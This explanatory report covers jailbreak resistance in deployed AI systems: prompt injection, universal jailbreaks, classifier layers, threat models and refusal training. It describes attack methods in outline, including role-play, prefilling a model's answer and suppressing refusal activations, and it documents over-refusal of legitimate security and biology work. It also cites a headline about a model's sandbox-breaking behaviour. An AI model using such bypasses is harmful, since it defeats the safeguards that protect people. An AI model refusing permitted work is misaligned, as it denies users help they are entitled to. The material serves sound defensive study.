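# Jailbreak Resistance and Default Safety Settings in Deployed AI Systems

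## What a jailbreak is and what protects a deployed AI system

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful use of the model. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In training, they learn things that could help a poisoner as well as a chemistry student. Companies that release them therefore train them to refuse certain requests, use separate programs to inspect inputs and outputs, and keep records so that staff can find abuse afterwards. Developers worry most about help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern in these areas is uplift, which is how much a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available.

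### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and ordinary misuse

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output (NIST, 2025). In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's own user. *SoK*, a survey of the field, gives a formal definition (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, rewrites it using some transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. The response has to be judged against the original P because T(P) may look nothing like it. The attack fails if the model answers T(P) without producing anything useful to the attacker.

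This definition assumes that a safeguard would otherwise block the request. If no safeguard covers a malicious request, making it is ordinary misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 summary of two years of testing, describes malicious requests that systems answered directly, without a jailbreak. The remedy in such cases is to extend the safeguards to cover the request, since making them harder to bypass would not help.

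Public claims of a jailbreak can be hard to judge. Soon after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. Readers can't settle such a dispute from a screenshot of a chemistry answer unless they also know whether the safeguards were meant to withhold that answer.

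In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who puts hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates the recruiter's instructions from the candidate's data. The attack harms the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong. A filter that looks for questions about weapons wouldn't catch it, because approving a CV is a harmless request.

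Sources use the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, contrasts the two. But OWASP, a body that ranks software security risks, classifies jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, as PurpleSec's *Jailbreak Prompts* notes. Anyone comparing two test results therefore has to check which attack the testers ran.

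### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Studies differ on how many requests count as most. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) requires detailed and specific answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of a domain's harmful requests. AISI looks for a technique that works across a range of malicious requests, with answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A statement that testers found no universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing which definition they used.

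Universal jailbreaks matter more than other jailbreaks because the worst harms take many steps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process needs help with nearly every step. The instructions must be exact, since general knowledge is not enough, and reliable, since a non-expert cannot check them. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs.

A jailbreak technique's overall success rate falls quickly when a task requires many answers. If a process requires ten answers and a technique obtains each one half the time, independently of the others, it obtains all ten in about one in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). A technique that works 95% of the time obtains all ten in about 60% of attempts. Attackers can improve their odds by retrying failed steps, but a novice cannot always tell that a step has failed.

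Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically of low to moderate severity. It also describes a milder category, minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that the safeguards were blocking as a precaution and that are very unlikely to be harmful. This ranking is sensible when causing harm takes a long process, but less reassuring when a single answer is enough.

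### One request through a hosted system

Three parties share control of a typical product. The developer makes the model, the deployer offers or uses a product built on it, and the user types the questions. One company can be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is when it runs its own chat service.

A hardware shop might rent a model from a developer and run it as an assistant on its website. A customer might then ask which cleaning products should never be shelved together. The question is harmless, but it touches on toxic chemistry, so whether the assistant answers depends on its safeguards.

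The request first passes through two accounts, the customer's with the shop and the shop's with the developer. At this layer, either company can check identities, cap the number of queries or ban someone, all measures on NIST's list. The shop's software then adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives along with the customer's message. This prompt might tell the model to discuss only household products. It influences the model's responses but can't guarantee compliance, because the model receives the instructions as more text. Prompt injection is possible for the same reason.

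The request then goes through the input check, which is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that judges whether a request or an answer should go through. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The permitted topics include the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals, so the customer's question passes. It then reaches the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse dangerous requests. This question doesn't trigger a refusal, so the model begins to answer.

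An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built, the classifier estimates after every token whether the whole answer will turn out harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. The software around the classifier matters as much as the classifier itself. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version for prize money, and one of them seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

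Finally, the system writes the exchange to a log, a protected record of what the user asked, what the system did and which safeguards acted. People might never read the entry about cleaning products. For Fable 5, Anthropic requires customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If a classifier had blocked the question on that model, the customer would have seen a notice and a weaker model would have handled the request.

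| Layer | Who usually controls it | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer and deployer, each for its own customers | Gone |
| System prompt | Deployer | Whoever runs the model writes it |
| Input check | Developer, deployer or both | Gone unless the new operator adds one |
| Refusal training | Developer | Still there, but cheap to remove |
| Output check | Developer, deployer or both | Gone unless the new operator adds one |
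| Log | Developer and deployer | Gone unless the new operator keeps one |

The user of a hosted system controls only the message and whatever settings the deployer exposes. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the weights), run the model and alter it. The person running it can switch off every outside check, and according to AISI, the developer can no longer fix weaknesses that people find. Anything the model never learned is still missing after release. AISI reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data keeps dangerous abilities out while sparing useful ones, though how precisely this works remains unclear.

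Engineers call stacking such layers defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that by November 2025 developers were combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, to limit the damage if one failed. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices whose holes do not line up. If two checks each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both.

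The weak point of that calculation is its assumption that the defences fail independently. NIST warns that detection systems may fail in the same places as the models they monitor. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) offers some evidence from two small open-weight models. Adding a second input defence to an existing one helped little. Adding a check on the output helped more, provided the model, which did its own checking, could recognise its harmful output. The study is small, but it suggests that deployers do better to add a check at a new stage than to add another at a stage they already cover.

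### False positives, missed cases and the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the score at which blocking begins. Suppose the shop customer's question scores 0.2 out of 1, a disguised request for weapons help scores 0.5, and a toxicology student's question scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 lets all three through, so the dangerous request is a missed case. A threshold of 0.4 blocks the dangerous request but also the student's question, which is a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. No threshold can avoid both errors unless the classifier scores the dangerous request higher than the student's question.

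Developers who worry more about missing harmful requests than about complaints deliberately set a low threshold for blocking, which also blocks some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this band of requests a safety margin. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but that is 3,800 more refusals in every million requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that defences against jailbreaks can also make a model worse at its ordinary tasks and more expensive to run.

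The number of missed cases also depends on the attack, which can be static (fixed in advance) or adaptive (changing in response to what the target does).

### From refusal training to layers

The field began with the finding that the right prompts could get safety-trained chatbots to break their rules. Xu and colleagues recount that simple role-play was enough to bypass the safety policies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. From 2023 researchers automated the search for prompts that worked, while most proposed defences still involved retraining the model itself. In January 2025 Sharma and colleagues showed that adding classifiers as an outer layer raised their system's refusal rate on a set of jailbreak attempts from 14% to over 95%. Several companies added similar layers. AISI attacked two leading systems released six months apart. It broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly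 known technique, while the second took over 7 hours and required a new one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a larger safety margin than on any earlier model, but suspended it three days later under a US government order prompted by a reported jailbreak.

### Why perfect resistance is not expected

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got past the filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust.

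A model's abilities extend further than its safety training, so it can interpret requests in forms that the training never covered. NIST names this as one source of jailbreaks. Another is that a model's tendency to follow instructions, which makes it useful, can conflict with its tendency to refuse. Defenders also have to anticipate every method of attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. A developer could avoid these problems by blocking everything remotely suspicious, but few people would want the resulting product.

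Developers therefore aim lower. In its June 2026 statement, Anthropic said it wanted jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be either narrow or very expensive to produce, with monitoring to catch those that succeed. Finding a jailbreak takes time and money, which is why FAR.AI states a model's resistance as the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal one. Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another. An attacker who succeeds may therefore get a much less capable model, though the gap between those two figures suggests that better attacks would reduce accuracy less.

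When jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find, attackers are also easier to detect, because they have to practise. Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack an older classifier system. The testers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses, roughly one for every 53,000 queries. Outside a sanctioned test, that many queries should stand out in a log, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts.

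Safeguards that make attacks costly or detect them may delay misuse even when they don't prevent it. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning that a capability exists and malicious users being able to exploit it cheaply. Defenders can use that time for work such as fixing vulnerable software or tightening rules. In November 2025 the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Once an open model has the same capability, anyone can remove its refusals, so a hosted system's safeguards probably delay misuse by a matter of months.

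## Deciding what to block and how much harmless use to lose

Before building safeguards, a developer needs what security engineers call a threat model. This is a written account of the harms to prevent, the people who might attempt them and how much more capable the AI model would make those people. Without one, the developer can only block by topic, and users ask far more harmless questions than harmful ones about topics such as chemistry or computer security.

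### Harms, attackers and uplift

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how specific a threat model can be. A model reaches what Anthropic calls CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model gives useful help with known attack techniques but needs people to complete a large operation, while a Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic placed the model behind Fable 5.1 at CB-1 and Tier 1, and judged that it was approaching Tier 2.

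Safeguards have to block different things depending on which attackers the developer wants to stop. A novice needs guidance that any expert would find elementary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes already employ experts and would want help with advanced research. That research looks much like the work of an ordinary laboratory, so a developer that tries to stop state programmes will also block some professional science.

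Uplift counts only what a model adds to existing tools, so there is little benefit in blocking information that any search returns. Blocking it delays an attacker by a few seconds and annoys everyone else who asks. There is also little benefit in blocking help that a weaker model gives freely. The jailbreak report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 came from Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic checked, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, so an attacker would have gained very little from that jailbreak.

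A threat model goes out of date as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. Today every vulnerability scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would provide no uplift.

Checking whether a search engine returns each fact can understate what a model adds, because a search engine may return every fact in a long process without explaining how the facts fit together or why an attempt failed. Using competitors' models as the baseline is also somewhat circular, because if each developer permits whatever the others permit, the most permissive one sets the standard for all of them.

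### Four categories of cyber request

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. Nearly all security skills are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, so the list sorts requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | What belongs there | Example | Intended treatment |
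|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Work that helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal or could do extreme harm | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Work that is dangerous in the wrong hands but routine for security professionals | Writing a working exploit for a company that has hired someone to test its defences | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
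| Low-risk dual use | Work that leans towards defence | Listing the services that a company exposes to the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Everyday work with almost no potential for abuse | Configuring a firewall or fixing a known bug | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Whether a high-risk request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is asking and whether they have permission, and a classifier can't verify either from the text. Users who state their authorisation may even be refused more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority, and cites a similar finding about authorisation in cybersecurity. To address this, Anthropic checks identities outside the conversation and gives vetted users looser safeguards.

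Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same flaw, and as low-risk if they could. This follows from the idea of uplift, but it is hard to apply, since a classifier would have to judge how obscure a flaw is before anyone has found it. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set a rule that is easier to apply. The model may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers receive. A company defending its own software has the source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. The rule is still rough, because some people examine binaries for innocent reasons, as Anthropic acknowledges, and attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

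The scheme also explicitly excludes cheating in games, automated purchasing and fraud without a technical component from these classifiers, though Anthropic blocks some such requests by other means. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a cyber risk either, and Anthropic publishes those prompts itself.

### Why Anthropic widened the safety margin

This scheme deliberately blocks much of the low-risk category and some benign requests as a safety margin. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only harmless content within the margin.

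Anthropic widened the margin for Fable 5 for two reasons. First, it wrote that the underlying model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so each missed request could do more damage. Second, it wanted to release the model sooner. It launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The width of the margin therefore depended on how good the classifiers were in June 2026 as well as how dangerous the model was.

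Outside pressure made Anthropic's safeguards broader still. In response to the Amazon report, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On security grounds alone, this looks like a poor trade for work that posed little danger, but Anthropic made it while working with the government to get the model back online.

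### What a threshold costs

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict threshold catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the harmless ones, while a loose threshold catches 90% and blocks 0.5%.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 5,000 |
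| Harmful share of all blocked requests | About 0.2% | About 1.8% |

Under either threshold, nearly everyone who gets blocked is innocent. Only one in 10,000 requests is harmful, so even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more blocks than the harmful requests do. Many justified complaints therefore don't prove that the threshold is wrong.

Moving from the loose threshold to the strict one stops nine additional harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 additional harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each harmful request stopped. The strict threshold is worth it if one missed request does more damage, on average, than 5,000 mistaken blocks. That is easy to believe when the request might contribute to a biological weapon but much harder when it might lead to a defaced website, so a developer has good reason to set different thresholds for different harms.

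The harm from a mistaken block also varies. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker model, so the user usually gets a worse answer instead of none. Attackers can rephrase and try again, so ten missed requests might all come from one persistent person. Only a more precise classifier reduces both mistaken blocks and missed requests at once.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt. Testers measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. Two especially common test sets are XSTest, which contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench, which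 contains 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but aren't.

The measured loss of harmless use depends heavily on which prompts are tested. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. On XSTest, the same defences raised refusals by about 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model. A developer that tests only on ordinary questions could miss most of the harmless requests that a defence blocks.

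Al Hasan and Biswas compared 21 open-weight models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench. They also measured how often each model produced unsafe content in response to toxic prompts. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), so a high refusal rate is no evidence that a model is safe. Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts but still produced unsafe content for 11.70% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. Within one classifier, a stricter threshold still reduces one error and increases the other, as in the threshold example, but models differ so much in the quality of their safety training that some do badly on both.

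Averages can also hide that refusals affect some groups more than others. In the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

The leading models now do well on the older tests of over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on prompts from public test sets and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated, leaving little room to tell models apart. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 refused none of the company's benign test prompts without a system prompt, and 0.34% on its chat service. This suggests that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests, but Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so it didn't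 measure how often the classifiers block such requests.

Figures from real use fill part of that gap. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption. The average covers all users, including people who never ask about biology or security. People who work in those fields learn more from the results of the testing company Vals AI, which recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

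Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier is not intended to block it. The classifier is designed to block requests in the high-risk category even when they come from a legitimate penetration tester, so those blocks wouldn't be counted.

### The complaint from defenders and biologists

Security professionals objected within a day of Fable 5's release. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said the model rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Security veteran Matt Suiche complained that asking for secure code got users downgraded to the weaker model, though he thought this understandable at such an early stage, according to AIChief. Biology users had similar trouble. When Business Insider tried simple questions about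 cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads online, the system switched to the weaker model (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026).

Such blocks can get in the way of urgent defensive work. A writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to help analyse a worm that was targeting it, but the tool refused under the safeguards on a model that preceded Fable 5. The scheme Anthropic later published for Fable 5 lists reverse-engineering malware as benign. Cyber safeguards can also affect people outside security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) noted that they took 5.1 points off Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

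Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that a group of security leaders had argued in a letter that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models also offered the capability in the Amazon report. If so, blocking it in Fable 5 barely slows attackers or defenders, since both can use the other models. Deciding what to block is hardest for work that only the newest model can do, because access to it helps both defenders and attackers most.

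Anthropic concedes much of the complaint. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its generally available models "block most cyber work" and that defenders need the most powerful tools. It says vetted professionals can apply for reduced blocking while it makes the classifiers more precise for everyone else. Block rates have since fallen. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks came from imprecise classifiers and added no safety.

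Biologists have gained less. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic defends the restriction on the grounds that beneficial and harmful research can closely resemble each other. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so scientists who want the underlying model's full abilities have to apply for access.

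## Training the model itself to refuse

Once a developer has decided what to block, it can train the model to refuse those requests. The training remains part of the model wherever it is deployed and adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, which is why retraining is among the most common defences that Xu and colleagues found in their survey. The training itself is expensive, because each new model needs its own round, with carefully chosen data and a lot of computing power.

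### Learning refusals from feedback

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which doesn't teach it to refuse. Developers add refusals afterwards by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to a prompt and people mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. If people consistently prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse that request and others like it. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the method, another AI model compares the answers using a list of written principles.

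Both methods use the written rules only to produce the preference labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) identifies this as a weakness, because the model has to learn the rules from examples instead of from their text. A model might learn to refuse any request that mentions poison. It would then turn away the toxicology student but still answer a dangerous request that used unfamiliar words.

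Refusals can also be shallow. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) cites several studies in which the first few tokens of an answer largely determined whether an ordinary chat model refused. Once a model has started refusing or helping, it tends to continue. Some services let the user write the opening of the model's answer, which has innocent uses such as fixing the format of a reply but could also be used to avoid a refusal.

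FAR.AI tested this weakness on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. A company that hosts a model can prevent users from doing this, but someone who runs downloaded weights controls all of the model's input, including the start of its answer.

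### Ranking instructions

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of the text a model reads, and the developer trains the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI's own system messages rank first, followed by messages from the company building the product, the user's messages, and the output of tools such as a search engine.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) states the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, with sources numbered from highest rank to lowest. The set of responses still allowed after source i is Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise. Suppose a system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234. If the user asks for a reply in French, the model should comply, because many of the remaining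 responses are in French. If the user asks for the PIN, the model should ignore the request, because none of the remaining responses contains it.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that a jailbreak is a failure of the hierarchy when it produces behaviour that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. The hierarchy therefore helps only if a higher-ranked message contains the relevant prohibition.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on exercises in following this ranking. Each exercise has a high-priority instruction simple enough for a short computer program to check, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model without safety guardrails writes a lower-priority message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction. The attacker tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, revises it using the result, and submits a final attempt. GPT-5-Mini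 earns a reward when the program finds that the model obeyed the high-priority instruction.

The researchers left jailbreaks themselves out of the exercises because no simple program can check whether an answer is dangerous, and a model trained on another model's grades may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. They included exercises in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it counts as a failure, because GPT-5-Mini could otherwise have scored well by refusing whenever a password came up.

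The training carried over to safety when the system prompt included a safety policy. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on difficult conversations resembling real use, with little loss of helpfulness. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers to attack the model on the exercise tasks, letting them refine their attacks as they went. Workers who beat a given task type on a given system shared a bounty, usually $510.

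| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after hierarchy training | 52 | 11.7% |
| The trained model with a check on its output | 43 | 7.1% |

These figures measure what people achieved with limited effort. When the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, though the output check slowed the climb. Hierarchy training also made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

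Gaps in the training data can go unnoticed for some time. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) separates each task into a goal and the constraints on how to reach it. It reports that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals, as when a system message asks for a translation and a lower-ranked message asks for something else. Fine-tuning two small open-weight models on such conflicts made them follow the hierarchy better on a wide range of tasks not seen in training.

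### Reasoning over a written policy

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches these models the text of the safety policy and how to apply it. The developer puts the relevant part of the policy into the prompts of a model trained only to be helpful, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model with access to the policy discards the poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts in the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, the same reward model scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

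In one example from OpenAI, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. The o1 model decoded the request, compared it with OpenAI's policy and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests.

Later experiments raise doubts about how much the reasoning affects whether a model refuses. Ri and colleagues studied four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. They trained a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and needs very little compute, to predict whether the model would refuse. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% using only the activations at the first token of the reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. In most cases, the outcome was already determined before the model wrote any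 visible reasoning.

When the researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated eight answers from that point, the answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more willing to answer both kinds, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The effect was more like moving a classifier's threshold than improving its accuracy.

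Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision can be a good one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Their models were also small, and they didn't specifically measure resistance to jailbreaks. More reasoning usually helps against jailbreaks, though on some older models it only made the harmful answer more detailed. A developer that wants to rely on reasoning should therefore test its own model with reasoning on and off, and also count how often it refuses harmless requests.

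Refusal training also works poorly when a model has to infer a harmful aim that no single sentence states. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every harmful objective that the model could retrieve directly from the text. When the model had to reconstruct the objective from fragments, 18% of one version's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe. The training also raised refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4%.

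This is much of why training alone hasn't been enough. Attackers look for requests unlike the training examples, and training the model to refuse more requests also makes it refuse more harmless ones. A separate check on the output can catch a harmful answer after the model fails to recognise that the request is harmful, as the last row of the OpenAI results suggests.

### Safe completion

Refusal training teaches a model to either accept or reject each request, which works poorly for dual-use questions. Someone who asks how a disease spreads between farms could be a vet or someone planning to spread it. Refusing would fail the vet, but a complete answer might help the other person cause an outbreak. Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, instead trains the model to give as much help as it safely can. The model might explain how farms prevent outbreaks but leave out anything that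 would help someone start one.

A grader provides the training signal by scoring each answer for both safety and helpfulness. A refusal is safe but earns little if a useful and harmless answer was possible. Guo and colleagues used this kind of grading in their hierarchy experiments. The model trained on all the exercises scored 0.957 for safety and 0.773 for helpfulness. Without the exercises that penalised needless refusals, safety rose to 0.974 but helpfulness fell to 0.613. A developer looking only at safety would have chosen the less helpful model for a safety gain of 0.017.

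That comparison tested the grading, not safe-completion training itself. The approach also depends on a grader that can identify which details would help an attacker, which is hard to do in advance. Someone could also combine many partial answers that are each acceptable, and a grader that judges one answer at a time won't detect this.

### Training on attacks and internal states

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model while training it, so that the model learns from its failures. *IH-Challenge* uses this method. Guo and colleagues suggest going further and training the attacker and defender together, though they suspect this would work only where a program can check the result, which it can't do for questions about weapons.

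Representation-level training targets a model's internal activations. Ri and colleagues' probe showed that these can differ measurably between prompts the model will refuse and prompts it will answer. In a 2024 method called circuit breakers, the developer records the model's activations on harmful text, then changes the parameters so that the same text produces very different activations. A second part of the training signal keeps activations on harmless text close to what they were. The training signal is therefore based on distances between activations instead of grades for answers. If the method works, when a model starts to produce harmful content, its output becomes incoherent and useless.

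This should make the wording of a request matter less and offer some protection even after a harmful answer has begun, when ordinary refusals are weakest. Harmful states are hard to separate from similar harmless ones, since a lecture on toxicology and instructions for a poisoner share much of their content. Access to activations also helps attackers. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* includes a method that switches off refusals by suppressing the activations associated with them, which anyone with the weights can do.

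### Simple defences in the prompt

A deployer that can't retrain a model can still change what the model reads. It can add a self-reminder, which is a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests however they are phrased, or have a model paraphrase each message first to try to remove the wording that makes a jailbreak work. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested both defenses on two small open-weight models, using 20 jailbreak prompts.

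| Defence | Successful attacks on Mistral-7B | Successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Self-reminder | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
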